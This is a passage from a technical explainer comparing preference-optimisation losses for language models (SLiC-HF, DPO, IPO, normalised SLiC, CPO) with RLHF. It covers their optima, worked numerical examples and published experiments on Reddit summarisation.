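| SLiC-HF ranking loss | 0 | 11 |
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.693 |

In the first pair, the SFT model already makes the preferred response about 148 times as probable as the rejected one. This log-probability margin of 5 exceeds δ, so the ranking term has no gradient. DPO still gives the pair's gradient a weight of 0.5, as it does for every pair at the start of training, when the log-ratio difference ρ is zero.

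In the second pair, the SFT model makes the rejected response about 22,000 times as probable as the preferred one. SLiC-HF trains on this pair until the margin has risen from −10 to 1, so ρ must reach 11. DPO starts with the same loss and weight as for the first pair, because its loss depends only on ρ. With β = 0.1, when ρ reaches 11, the preferred response leads by 1.1 in implicit reward and DPO still trains on the pair with a weight of 0.25.

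A pair's starting position can be separated from the change during training by writing the ranking term as

max(0, δ − m_ref − ρ)

where m_ref is the SFT model's own margin on the pair, 5 or −10 here. The required change is δ − m_ref, which differs from pair to pair. Under DPO, a label is evidence about the reward, to be combined with whatever the reference model already believes. Under SLiC-HF, a label states the right order, and a policy that already has the order right by a sufficient margin has nothing more to learn from it.

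Many later works add a reference model to the margin but keep the SLiC name. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (2024) applies the hinge to the log-ratio difference and calls the result SLiC, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls a loss of this kind SLiC-HF. With the reference model included, the two pairs above would start with equal losses, as they do in DPO.

The second pair is a common case. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) measured how often language models give the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. Reference models rarely did well, and DPO rarely reversed a wrong order. Two models trained with DPO, Zephyr-7B-DPO and Tulu-2-DPO-7B, ordered only 42% of pairs correctly on one dataset. This is partly because preferred responses tend to be longer, and longer responses have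 lower log-probabilities. Dividing the log-probabilities by length raised the figures to 54% and 53%.

The optimum that RLHF and DPO share can also keep the wrong order, as in the earlier example of a bad reference model. Chen and colleagues show that ρ at that optimum equals log(α/(1 − α))/β, where α is the share of people who prefer y_w. Suppose 70% prefer it in the second pair and β = 0.1. Then ρ is about 8.5 and the margin about −1.5, so the rejected response is still 4.6 times as probable as the preferred one. The preferred response becomes the more probable one only if more than 73.1% of people prefer it, or more than 99.3% when β is 0.5. SLiC-HF's ranking term, taken alone, would bring the margin to 1 in all these cases.

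Ranking responses correctly doesn't necessarily make a language model better. Chen and colleagues don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. Users see what the policy generates, and both responses in a pair may be so improbable that their order makes no practical difference.

### What SLiC-HF learns when people disagree

The three-response example used for RLHF and DPO shows how far SLiC-HF's best policy can differ from theirs. The reference probabilities of A, B and C were (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the rewards were (0, 1, 2), and with β = 1 the best policy for both RLHF and DPO was (0.179, 0.292, 0.529). Suppose again that people compare the three pairs equally often and choose according to the Bradley-Terry model.

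Without the imitation term and with δ = 1, the ranking loss is lowest at (0.090, 0.245, 0.665). C is e times as probable as B, and B is e times as probable as A, so each gap in log-probability equals the margin. Widening either gap would increase the loss on the minority of labels that go the other way by more than it reduced the loss on the rest. This result doesn't depend on the reference probabilities, so any starting model would reach it, provided that the policy can represent every distribution and training finds the minimum.

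The sizes of the rewards hardly affect SLiC-HF's answer either. If they triple to (0, 3, 6), the share of people who prefer B to A rises from 73% to 95%. The RLHF optimum moves to (0.006, 0.069, 0.925), but the SLiC-HF answer stays the same, because the hinge loss depends mainly on which response the majority prefers and very little on how large the majority is.

Adding the imitation term makes the best policy depend on the reference model again. With λ = 1 and target texts sampled from the reference model, that policy is (0.188, 0.300, 0.512). It is close to the RLHF optimum for the original rewards only by coincidence, because tripling the rewards would change the RLHF optimum but still leaves this policy unchanged. The published method therefore has a different optimum from RLHF and DPO, and no choice of δ and λ makes it respond to rewards in the same way in general.

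Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, saw a similar pattern in a toy experiment. Their "responses" were numbers between −10 and 10, and a simulated annotator preferred some regions to others. When they trained with SLiC-HF-direct, δ smoothed the learned distribution unevenly, which they attribute to δ limiting the difference in log-probability between any two responses. Setting λ to 1 pulled the distribution back towards the starting model. They also proved which distribution training should recover for methods with a logistic loss, including DPO. Their theorem does not cover the hinge loss that SLiC-HF uses, and they wrote that the learning properties of this loss need more study.

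### The imitation term as a KL divergence

According to Zhao and colleagues, the imitation term keeps the policy close to the SFT model, much as the KL penalty does in RLHF. A short calculation shows how far the comparison holds. Suppose the target texts come from some distribution q. The average of −log π(y) over these texts can be split into two parts:

average of −log π(y) = KL(q, π) + (average of −log q(y))

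The last part does not depend on the policy, so minimising the imitation term means minimising KL(q, π). RLHF penalises KL(π, π_ref), where the policy comes first. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) calls this a reverse KL divergence and also considers forward KL, the kind in the imitation term.

The distribution q depends on where developers get y_ref.

| Target text y_ref | Distribution that the term pulls towards |
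|---|---|
| Summaries from the SFT dataset | What the Reddit posters wrote |
| Best-ranked of the SFT model's eight candidates | The SFT model's output after best-of-8 selection |
| Samples from the SFT model | The SFT model itself |
| The preferred response in each pair | The mixture of sources behind the winning responses |

Zhao and colleagues tested the first two options in the SLiC-HF paper. Dumoulin and colleagues also list samples from the SFT model and preferred responses as possible targets, and *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (2024) writes the SLiC-HF loss with the preferred response as the target. Only samples from the SFT model make the regularisation term equal to KL(π_ref, π), up to a constant. Summaries from the SFT dataset nearly do so if the SFT model has imitated its data well. The best-ranked candidates pull the policy towards text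 that is already better than the SFT model's average output, so the term helps improve the policy as well as keeping it close to the SFT model.

Reversing the order of the models in the KL divergence also reverses which changes it penalises heavily. Suppose the policy moves half of its probability onto a response to which the reference model gives a probability of 10⁻²⁰, and halves the probability of everything else. KL(π, π_ref) is then about 22, but KL(π_ref, π) is only 0.69. The new response has almost no effect on the imitation term, which increases only because the old responses have become less likely. The term becomes very large if the policy abandons responses that the reference model produces often, a change that RLHF penalises lightly.

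The restraint seems to have helped only modestly in the 2022 experiments. When Zhao and colleagues removed it, about 85% of the gain over the fine-tuned model remained. They also tried restraining the model with a KL divergence between its next-token probabilities and the fine-tuned model's, measured along the target text, and this performed about as well as imitation. Imitation doesn't need a second copy of the SFT model, which was one reason for using it in SLiC-HF. However, the models in these experiments were trained on rankings of their own candidates, so the results may not carry over to pairs written by other models.

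### The original experiments on Reddit summaries

The SLiC-HF experiments of 2023 used the TL;DR task and two sizes of T5, an openly available language model from Google. A model with 770 million parameters generated most of the summaries, and models with 11 billion parameters did the ranking and reward scoring. The main automatic measure was the share of posts for which the ranking model placed the policy's summary above the Reddit poster's own.

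| Method | Average words | Ranker win rate against human references |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 23.6 | 44.96% |
| More SFT on preferred summaries from the human comparisons | 31.2 | 51.65% |
| More SFT on the best of eight candidates, chosen by the ranking model | 28.3 | 65.43% |
| SLiC-HF-direct | 41.0 | 82.92% |
| Sample-and-rank with the reward model | 38.4 | 82.42% |
| Sample-and-rank with the ranking model | 38.0 | 86.21% |

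The SLiC-HF rows use summaries from the SFT dataset as y_ref. Using the best-ranked candidates instead raised the sample-and-rank results by about one percentage point with the reward model and lowered them by about one point with the ranking model.

One version of further SFT imitates the preferred summaries from the same human comparisons that SLiC-HF-direct uses. This raised the win rate by about 7 points, while SLiC-HF-direct, which trains on both the preferred and the rejected summaries, raised it by about 38. Most of the gain seems to come from the contrast between preferred and rejected summaries.

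The win rates need to be read with some caution. The ranking model that judged the summaries also labelled the training pairs for the policy with the 86.21% win rate, so that policy was trained on the judge's own preferences. SLiC-HF-direct did not use those labels, but its summaries kept getting longer during training, and Zhao and colleagues used the ranking model to choose the checkpoint they reported. All the SLiC-HF policies also wrote much longer summaries than the human references, which averaged 27.1 words.

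Human judgements support the main result. For 100 posts, crowd workers compared the human reference with summaries from the SFT model, a model with further SFT, and a SLiC-HF sample-and-rank policy. They chose the SLiC-HF summary as the best 73% of the time and the human reference 13%. Average quality on a five-point scale was 3.82 for SLiC-HF and 3.17 for the references. Workers also preferred SLiC-HF summaries when the researchers grouped them by length relative to the reference, so length alone does not explain the preference.

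Increasing the summarising model from 770 million to 11 billion parameters raised the ranker win rate to 96.10%, compared with 62.34% for the SFT model of the same size. For the smaller model, sampling 64 candidates instead of eight made almost no difference, giving a win rate of 86.41%.

### The comparison with PPO

Zhao and colleagues also compared SLiC-HF with OpenAI's RLHF policy, which had about 6 billion parameters. Crowd workers compared new SLiC-HF summaries with the RLHF summaries that Stiennon and colleagues had already released. Zhao and colleagues didn't run PPO themselves, because they considered it hard to implement and tune correctly.

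| T5 model (770M) | OpenAI model (6B) | Human preference, T5 to OpenAI | Average words, T5 and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | SFT | 56% to 44% | 23.7 and 24.6 |
| Sample-and-rank, reward model | RLHF with PPO | 56% to 44% | 38.4 and 33.0 |
| Sample-and-rank, ranking model | RLHF with PPO | 66% to 34% | 36.9 and 33.0 |

Only the 66% to 34% result was statistically significant. Zhao and colleagues concluded that SLiC-HF performs about as well as PPO when it uses a reward model, and better than PPO when it uses a ranking model. But the SLiC-HF summaries were longer than PPO's, and the researchers describe the win rates as similar when length is controlled for.

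The SFT row shows that the T5 model had the same 56% to 44% lead before either side learned from preferences, so the reward-model version of SLiC-HF finished no further ahead than it began. The two sides also differed in architecture and in the size of the model that judged the summaries, with 11 billion parameters for SLiC-HF and about 6 billion for PPO, although Zhao and colleagues report that these models were similarly accurate. The experiment shows that a small model trained by ranking could match a well-known RLHF model on this task. Isolating the effect of the loss would have required training both methods from the same SFT model, with the same labels.

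## The case that DPO and SLiC differ only in their loss function

Many researchers treat DPO and SLiC as one method with a choice of loss function, although SLiC-HF as Zhao and colleagues published it has a different best policy from DPO. On this view, both train the language model itself as a classifier that predicts which of two responses a person will prefer. *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes DPO as logistic regression on preference data and SLiC as "almost" a support vector machine, two standard classifiers from statistics. All six people who wrote the SLiC-HF paper also worked on this one, so the comparison comes from people who knew the method well.

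### Preference learning as classification

A binary classifier assigns one of two labels to an input. Here the input is a prompt with two responses, and the label records which response the person chose. The classifier computes a score, which is positive if it predicts the first response and negative if it predicts the second. The aim is to minimise the number of wrong predictions, but that number changes only when a score crosses zero, so it gives no gradient to follow. Statisticians replace it with a loss function that falls as the score moves in the right direction. Logistic regression uses the logistic loss, and a support vector machine uses the hinge loss.

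The reward model in RLHF is already a classifier of this kind, with the difference between two rewards as its score. DPO replaces that score with βρ, the difference in implicit reward. Liu and colleagues point out that this score has a fixed slope and no bias term, so training fits only the language model.

Losses other than the logistic loss also fit this description. The logistic loss is the natural choice under the Bradley-Terry model, because minimising it maximises the probability of the observed labels. But a classifier, such as a support vector machine, can predict labels well without estimating probabilities.

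### Removing the "almost"

SLiC-HF's ranking term is max(0, δ − margin), where the margin is log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x). Liu and colleagues set γ = 1/δ and rescale the term to

max(0, 1 − γ[log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x)])

This is a hinge loss whose score is γ times the margin. The published SLiC-HF loss differs from DPO's in more than the shape of the curve, because its score contains no reference model and the loss has an added imitation term.

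Liu and colleagues fix the score by dividing each of the policy's probabilities by the reference model's. The margin becomes the log-ratio difference ρ, and the loss becomes

max(0, 1 − γρ)

They call this normalised SLiC loss "hinge-norm", and γ plays the same role in it as β does in DPO. Their default of γ = 0.05 is far below the original SLiC-HF setting of δ = 1, which is equivalent to γ = 1. With γ = 0.05, a pair's loss reaches zero only when ρ reaches 20, compared with 1 when γ = 1.

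They also drop the imitation term because they found it made little difference. In a test on Reddit summaries with the original, unnormalised hinge loss, they tried weights of 0, 0.5, 5, 50 and 500 for the term. At every weight, PaLM 2-L, a Google language model acting as judge, preferred the policy's summaries to the reference texts between 67.3% and 67.8% of the time.

This is weak evidence for dropping the term in general. The SFT model had written both responses in every training pair, so training was unlikely to push the policy towards unfamiliar text. Pairs written by other models would be a harder test. It is also odd that a weight of 500 didn't outweigh the ranking term and lower the win rate, and Liu and colleagues don't explain why.

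With both changes, DPO and normalised SLiC compute the same score from the same pairs and differ only in the loss function they apply to it. The match with a support vector machine is still limited to the loss function, because a textbook support vector machine also penalises large parameters.

### One formula for the family

*Generalized Preference Optimization* takes the idea further. Its general loss is

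average of f(βρ) over the preference pairs

where f can be almost any loss from the literature on binary classification. The main requirement is that f slopes downwards at zero, so that training starts by raising the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Three choices of f give methods that already existed.

| Method | f(v), where v = βρ | Loss at v = −2 | v = 0 | v = 1 | v = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
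| DPO (logistic) | log(1 + e^(−v)) | 2.13 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Normalised SLiC (hinge) | max(0, 1 − v) | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| IPO (squared) | (v − 1)² | 9 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

The last column shows how the methods treat a pair that the policy already ranks correctly by a wide margin. DPO still pushes the margin slightly wider, normalised SLiC does nothing, and IPO pushes the margin back towards 1.

The same recipe yields new methods from three textbook classification losses that the paper tries, none of which had a counterpart in preference training. One is the exponential loss, which the classification algorithm AdaBoost uses. This is a good argument for the classification view. DPO's loss came from solving the RLHF objective, but someone with a list of classification losses could have found it, along with several others, by substitution.

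### Theorem 1 and its consequence for RLHF

The paper's Theorem 1 connects the whole family to RLHF. Suppose a developer trains a reward model by minimising the average of f(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), then finds the policy that maximises this reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. According to the theorem, the same policy minimises the average of f(βρ).

The reasoning is the same as for DPO. The difference between two rewards equals βρ for the best policy under those rewards, so a reward function and its best policy have the same loss, whatever f is. If a reward function has the lowest possible loss, its best policy must therefore have the lowest loss of any policy.

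The theorem is very general because its proof doesn't depend on the shape of f, but it matches each method only to RLHF with a reward model trained on the same loss. That loss is logistic for DPO, hinge for normalised SLiC and squared for IPO. The theorem doesn't show that these three kinds of RLHF are equivalent to each other. RLHF developers normally use the logistic loss, so "SLiC is equivalent to RLHF" is true only of a kind of RLHF that they rarely use.

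### Direction without strength

A prompt with just two responses shows how far the three losses can disagree. Suppose the reference model gives each response a probability of 0.5, β = 1, and a share p of people prefer the better response. If v is the better response's lead in implicit reward, the expected loss is

p · f(v) + (1 − p) · f(−v)

The expected logistic loss is lowest at v = log(p/(1 − p)), and the expected squared loss is lowest at v = 2p − 1. The expected hinge loss is lowest at v = 1 whatever the size of the majority, unless it is unanimous. Between v = −1 and v = 1, the expected hinge loss is 1 − (2p − 1)v, which falls as v grows if most people prefer the better response. Beyond v = 1, only the labels that disagree with the majority contribute, and the expected loss rises as (1 − p)(1 + v).

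With equal reference probabilities and β = 1, the policy gives the better response a probability of σ(v).

| Share who prefer the better response | Logistic (DPO) | Hinge (normalised SLiC) | Squared (IPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.731 | 0.550 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.731 | 0.646 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.731 | 0.727 |

DPO reproduces the preference probabilities exactly in this case. Normalised SLiC treats a narrow majority and near-unanimity alike, so it keeps the direction of the preference but loses its strength. IPO keeps some of the strength but compresses it, and never gives the better response a preference probability above 0.731. These IPO figures use the scaling in *Generalized Preference Optimization* and correspond to β = 0.5 in the IPO objective that Azar and colleagues defined.

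At the smaller values of β that developers often use, all three policies become more extreme. If 60% of raters prefer the better response and β = 0.1, its probability is 0.983 under DPO, 0.881 under IPO and 0.99995 under the hinge loss of normalised SLiC.

Normalised SLiC gives the same result whether a large or small majority prefers a response, which matters most when the reference model favours the worse response. Suppose the reference model gives A a probability of 0.9 and B a probability of 0.1, β = 1, and 95% of people prefer B. DPO and ordinary RLHF raise B's probability to 0.68. Normalised SLiC raises it only to 0.23, and would raise it to the same value if 55% preferred B.

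*Generalized Preference Optimization* acknowledges the difference in an appendix. It cites a standard result on classification, which implies that a classifier trained with any of the losses the paper lists predicts the majority's choice when it can give every pair its own score. It adds that the sizes of the predictions can still differ drastically between losses. Language models don't give every pair its own score, because each response has a single implicit reward, and the paper only conjectures that some of these results carry over to language models.

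### When the hinge loss has several minimisers

The hinge loss can have many global minimisers, although Theorem 1 refers to "the" global minimiser. With two responses and an even split of opinion, every v from −1 to 1 has the same expected loss. If everyone agrees, every v of 1 or more has a loss of zero. Such agreement is common because many datasets have only one label per pair. Training that starts from the reference model will usually stop soon after v reaches 1, but larger values of v have the same loss.

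With three responses, the hinge loss can have several minimisers even when every preference is moderate, though it has only one in the earlier example. That example had responses A, B and C, with reference probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), rewards (0, 1, 2) and β = 1. If people compare each pair equally often and choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, normalised SLiC gives B an implicit reward 1 higher than A's, and C an implicit reward 1 higher than B's. These gaps equal the true reward differences, so its best policy is (0.179, 0.292, 0.529), the same as for RLHF and DPO. If the rewards are tripled, the RLHF optimum changes but the normalised SLiC optimum does not, so the two no longer match.

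Halving the rewards to (0, 0.5, 1) causes a different problem. About 62% of people now prefer B to A, 62% prefer C to B, and 73% prefer C to A. The hinge loss is lowest when C leads A by exactly 1, but B can be anywhere between them. These three policies have the same loss:

| Position of B | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied with A | 0.372 | 0.223 | 0.405 |
| Halfway between A and C | 0.325 | 0.322 | 0.353 |
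| Tied with C | 0.269 | 0.439 | 0.292 |

The middle row is the optimum for DPO and for ordinary RLHF. A normalised SLiC run could end at any of the three rows, and in the top row the model has learned nothing from the 62% who prefer B to A. This happens because the hinge loss on any single pair is lowest at a lead of 1. If B leads A by 1 and C leads B by 1, C leads A by 2, so the three pairs can't all be at their minimum together. Logistic loss avoids this conflict when the Bradley-Terry model holds, because the best lead of C over A is then the sum of the best leads of B over A and C over B.

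Theorem 1 still holds here, but it matches one set of solutions to another. A reward model trained with a hinge loss has the same freedom in where it places B, and each reward function it might learn corresponds to one of the policies.

### SLiC-HF as published

The claim that only the loss function differs is correct for DPO and normalised SLiC, but not for SLiC-HF as Zhao and colleagues published it. *Generalized Preference Optimization* cites their paper for its hinge loss and mentions the original method's supervised term, which it sets aside, but doesn't mention that the original ranking term has no reference model.

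SLiC-HF's ranking term, at least, fits into the family if we take the reference model to be uniform, giving every possible response the same probability. Dividing by a uniform reference model doesn't change the margin, so the ranking term is the general loss with a hinge, a uniform reference model and β = 1/δ. By Theorem 1, it then has the same solution as RLHF with a hinge-trained reward and a penalty for moving away from the uniform distribution.

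This makes SLiC-HF's ranking term a classifier in the full sense, but the matching version of RLHF is strange, because it keeps the policy close to a uniform distribution over all strings of tokens, which produces gibberish. Staying close to that distribution keeps the policy's output varied but doesn't preserve anything the SFT model has learned. In SLiC-HF, only the imitation term explicitly preserves what the SFT model has learned, and that term is not a loss on preference pairs.

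In the example with reference probabilities of 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, with δ = 1 and no imitation term, the published ranking loss raises B to 0.731 for any majority preferring B short of unanimity, compared with 0.23 for normalised SLiC. Both versions use the same hinge and labels, so the whole difference comes from dividing by π_ref. They give identical answers in the example with equal reference probabilities.

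A better description of the methods needs two choices, the curve and the score.

| Score | Logistic loss | Hinge loss | Squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio difference, with π_ref | DPO | Normalised SLiC | IPO |
| Log-probability margin, without π_ref | CPO | SLiC-HF | IPO without π_ref |

Contrastive preference optimisation (CPO), a method developed for machine translation, also adds an imitation term, with the preferred response as its target. CPO is therefore closer to SLiC-HF than DPO is. If SLiC-HF also uses the preferred response as its target, CPO and SLiC-HF differ only in their loss function and the weights they use.

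### How much the curve and the reference model matter

Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, treat the two choices separately. They write the loss as a function ℓ of

log(π(y_w|x)/μ(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x)/μ(y_l|x))

where μ, the base policy, can be the reference model or simply 1. Unlike many accounts, theirs lists SLiC-HF correctly, with a hinge loss, μ = 1 and a separate imitation term.

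They then ask how close a trained policy comes to an ideal policy π*, whose log-ratio differences minimise the expected loss on every pair at once. Let ε be the amount by which the trained policy's average loss exceeds that of π*. In the preprint, their Theorem 3.6 bounds the average KL divergence from π* to the trained policy by

√(ε/c) + √(Cε/c) + (e^R/2) · (Cε/c)

Here c measures how strongly the loss curves near its minimum, C measures how poorly the training pairs cover the responses that π* would give, and R limits the size of the log-ratio differences. The paper's lemmas imply that the first term should also contain C, but this doesn't change the roles of c and R.

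The curvature c matters because where the loss curve is nearly flat, a small excess loss does little to guarantee that the policy is close to the ideal one. The squared loss has the same curvature everywhere, but the curvature of the logistic loss falls from 0.25 at a score of 0 to about 0.007 at 5 and about 0.00005 at 10. A DPO policy with large log-ratio differences can therefore have almost the lowest possible loss and still be far from the ideal policy. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the squared loss is the best choice for this bound.

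The bound compares each policy with the optimum π* for its own loss. In the two-response example with 80% agreement, the target is 0.80 for a DPO policy and 0.646 for an IPO policy. An IPO policy can therefore land reliably near its target without being near the RLHF optimum. The paper behind this result acknowledges that the squared loss relies on a less realistic preference model than Bradley-Terry, one in which probabilities rise linearly with reward.

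The theorem doesn't settle the case of SLiC either. It assumes that a single policy can minimise the loss on every pair at once. With the hinge loss, no policy can do this when people rank three responses in a strict order with some dissent on each pair. All three leads would have to equal 1, but the first response's lead over the third is the sum of the other two leads. The version published at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning relaxes this assumption, but Agarwal and colleagues then require a loss with positive curvature everywhere, which the hinge loss lacks because it consists of straight lines.

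The base policy μ changes the target, although it doesn't appear in the bound. With logistic loss and Bradley-Terry preferences, setting μ to the reference model makes π* the RLHF optimum. Setting μ to 1 discards the reference model's information about the responses and makes π* proportional to the exponential of the reward alone. In the three-response example with rewards (0, 1, 2), changing μ from the reference model to 1 moves the target from (0.179, 0.292, 0.529) to (0.090, 0.245, 0.665).

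On the Reddit summaries, Agarwal and colleagues tested logistic loss and squared loss, each with and without the reference model. They used a T5 model with 770 million parameters and had the language model Gemini 1.0 Ultra judge the results.

| Loss | Base policy | Average log-ratio difference at the end | Quality during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | Reference model (DPO) | 73.2 | Peaked at about 2,000 steps, then collapsed |
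| Logistic | 1 | 72.9 | Peaked at about 2,000 steps, then collapsed |
| Squared | Reference model (IPO) | 4.7 | Stayed stable, best overall |
| Squared | 1 | 4.9 | Stayed stable, slightly worse |

For the runs without π_ref, the third column gives the difference in plain log-probabilities. The choice of curve mattered more than the reference model in this experiment. With squared loss, dropping the reference model made the policy consistently worse. With logistic loss, the results were mixed, and the policy without the reference model was slightly ahead until about 5,000 steps, by which time both had collapsed.

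These runs support the theory only loosely. With R at about 73, the factor e^R exceeds 10³¹, so the bound for the logistic runs is far too large to predict anything. Agarwal and colleagues also added a small KL penalty towards the reference model, so the policies with μ = 1 were not entirely independent of it. They did not test the hinge loss, so the experiment can't show whether it behaves more like the logistic or the squared loss.

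### A later attempt at unification

A survey by Raheja and Pochhi (2026), *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, repeats the classification view and adds to the confusion over names. They list the logistic, squared and hinge losses on βρ as DPO, IPO and SLiC-HF, but the hinge entry is normalised SLiC, since it contains the reference model. They also call the general loss ΨPO and credit it to Azar and colleagues, but it comes from *Generalized Preference Optimization*. In Azar and colleagues' work, Ψ transforms the probability that people prefer a response, inside an objective with an explicit KL penalty.

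Raheja and Pochhi's broader scheme is more useful. They sort methods by the preference model behind the loss, by how the method limits drift from the reference model, and by whether the training pairs are fixed or come from the current policy. DPO and normalised SLiC differ only in the preference model. The published SLiC-HF also limits drift differently from DPO, because it relies on imitation instead of a reference model in the loss. Its sample-and-rank variant also trains on pairs from the SFT model instead of the original human comparisons.

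## Whether the equivalence survives limited models and limited data

The proofs that RLHF and DPO have the same solution assume that the models can represent their targets and that labels are plentiful. Real training runs don't fully meet either assumption. Several groups of researchers have studied what happens in that case, and most conclude that the two methods give different results, though the findings don't always favour the same method.

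### Unlimited data, limited models

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* still assumes unlimited data and perfect training, but allows the reward model or the policy to be too limited to represent its target. It scores each method's final policy on the RLHF objective, with the true reward in place of the learned one.

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model is too weak |
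|---|---|---|
| Policy can represent the optimum | Equal | DPO at least as good |
| Policy is too weak | RLHF at least as good | Either can win, but equal if both models have the same limits |

The two "at least as good" results follow almost directly from the definitions. With a correct reward, RLHF picks the highest-scoring policy that the model can represent, and DPO can't do better because it chooses from the same policies. With an adequate policy, DPO finds the true optimum, so RLHF can at best match it. The paper shows with a three-response example that the gap can be large.

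Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, a formal one (A), a casual one (B) and an awkward mixture of the two (C). A and B each have a reward of 1, and C has a reward of 0. The reference model gives each answer a probability of one third, and β = 0.1. A limited policy can adjust only the balance between formal and casual, so C's log-ratio, log(π/π_ref), always lies halfway between A's and B's, and the policy can't make C less likely than both of the others. A reward model with the same limit has to score C halfway between A and B.

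| Limited model | RLHF policy (A, B, C) | Score | DPO policy (A, B, C) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0.50, 0.50, 0.00) | 0.959 | (0.50, 0.50, 0.00) | 0.959 |
| Policy only | (1.00, 0.00, 0.00) | 0.890 | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 0.667 |
| Reward model only | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 0.667 | (0.50, 0.50, 0.00) | 0.959 |
| Both | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 0.667 | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 0.667 |

In the second row, RLHF gives up B to get rid of C, and writes A almost every time. It could equally well keep B and drop A. DPO can't do this, because its loss measures how well the policy predicts people's choices. Ranking A above C means ranking B below C, which most people would reject. It also means ranking A above B, on which people are evenly split. The loss is therefore lowest with no tilt, and the policy keeps writing C, the bad answer, a third of the time. In the third row, the same problem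 affects the reward model. The best fit gives all three responses the same score, so RLHF returns the reference model.

The policy DPO learns in the second row also depends on which pairs annotators compare, as Gopalan and colleagues predict for a policy that can't express the true reward. If annotators compare A with C three times as often as they compare each of the other pairs, DPO's policy becomes (0.90, 0.01, 0.09) and its score rises to 0.837, although nobody's preferences have changed. RLHF with an adequate reward model would return the same policy as before.

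When the reward model and the policy have the same limits, RLHF and DPO fit the same set of possible rewards to the same labels, so they find the same reward and end at the same policy. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) had already proved in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* a version of this result that holds for any number of labels. A shortage of data therefore separates the methods only if something also makes the reward easier to learn than the policy.

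If one model has looser limits than the other, neither RLHF nor DPO is always better. In one example from *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, the reward model can represent only one reward function, which wrongly ranks B below C. RLHF still beats DPO by 0.729 to 0.667, because leaning towards A happens to make C rarer. In another example, a more flexible reward model makes RLHF overshoot and score below DPO, but at the paper's settings the two scores differ by only about 0.000005.

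### What online DPO changes

Online DPO, which trains on fresh pairs from the current policy, doesn't help when only the policy is too weak, even if the new labels follow people's true preferences. The paper proves this for PILAF, a sampler that other researchers designed to bring online DPO's updates closer to those of RLHF. The example again has two good responses and one bad one, now with rewards of 12, 12 and 0 and β = 1. The policy can make A at most 55 times as likely as B, and B at most 55 times as likely as A. Ordinary and online DPO both stay at the reference model, which scores 8.0, while RLHF reaches 9.9.

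Fresh pairs can help when the policy and the reward model share the same limits. Suppose the rewards for A, B and C are 24, 12 and 0, and C's log-ratio must still lie halfway between the other two. RLHF and ordinary DPO both give A, B and C probabilities of about (0.59, 0.13, 0.28), which scores 15.6. This is a compromise, because people prefer B to C and the model can't raise A without pushing B below C. Online DPO reaches (0.87, 0.02, 0.12) and scores 20.3. As its policy moves towards A, it generates B less often, so comparisons between B and C become very rare in its training data. By the end it compares A with C about 55 times as often as B with C.

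Online DPO does best in this example by using labels that the other two methods don't have. A developer using RLHF could also collect new labels and retrain the reward model, so the result is at least as much evidence for the value of new labels as for DPO.

### Limited data in linear models

In *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024) derived how quickly each method improves as annotators label more pairs, using simple models in which fixed numerical features describe each response. The reward is a weighted sum of d_R features. The policy's log-probability, before rescaling makes the probabilities add up to 1, is a weighted sum of d_P features. They measured how far each method's policy falls short of the highest possible true reward, without subtracting a KL penalty.

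Part of the shortfall comes from the penalty used in training, which keeps both policies from reaching the highest reward. The rest comes from having only n labelled pairs. This second part is about √(d_R/n) for RLHF and d_P/(βn) for DPO, leaving out constants, logarithms and the effect of how well the pairs cover the features. With 100 features in each model, the orders of magnitude are as follows.

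| Labelled pairs | RLHF | DPO, β = 1 | DPO, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 100,000 | 0.03 | 0.001 | 0.01 |

Rewards in this analysis lie between 0 and 1, so a bound of 1 on the shortfall is no guarantee. DPO's figure drops below RLHF's once n exceeds d/β², which is 100 pairs when β = 1 and 10,000 when β = 0.1. DPO's error grows without limit as β approaches zero, so a developer can't escape the penalty by making β tiny. The best β is about √(d_P/n), which makes DPO's error about the same size. RLHF's error has the same form but depends on the number of reward features instead of policy features, so the method whose model needs fewer features has the advantage. Nika and colleagues expect this to be RLHF in tasks with many steps, where a simple reward can require a complicated policy.

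The analysis also covers a true reward that no weighted sum of the features can match. If the best fit is off by at most ε, RLHF can have an extra error of up to 2ε, which more data doesn't remove. Lowering β as the data grow can shrink DPO's extra error, provided its policy class contains the optimum. This agrees with the entry for a weak reward model in the table of four cases.

The different rates need careful interpretation when d_R and d_P are equal. If the features are also identical, fitting the reward model and training the DPO policy are the same logistic regression. The two methods then return the same policy for any n, provided they use the same β and no cap on the size of the weights affects the fit. In that case, the gaps between the columns must come from how the proofs bound each method. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* likewise finds that the methods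 need the same amount of data when both models share one set of features for whole responses. Any real difference has to come from how a language model builds a response out of tokens.

### Why a policy has more to learn than a reward model

A reward model scores a finished response, but a policy has to choose the first token before the rest exists, so it needs some estimate of where each choice will lead. The RLHF optimum can also be written one token at a time:

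π*(y_t | x, earlier tokens) ∝ π_ref(y_t | x, earlier tokens) · exp(q*(y_t)/β)

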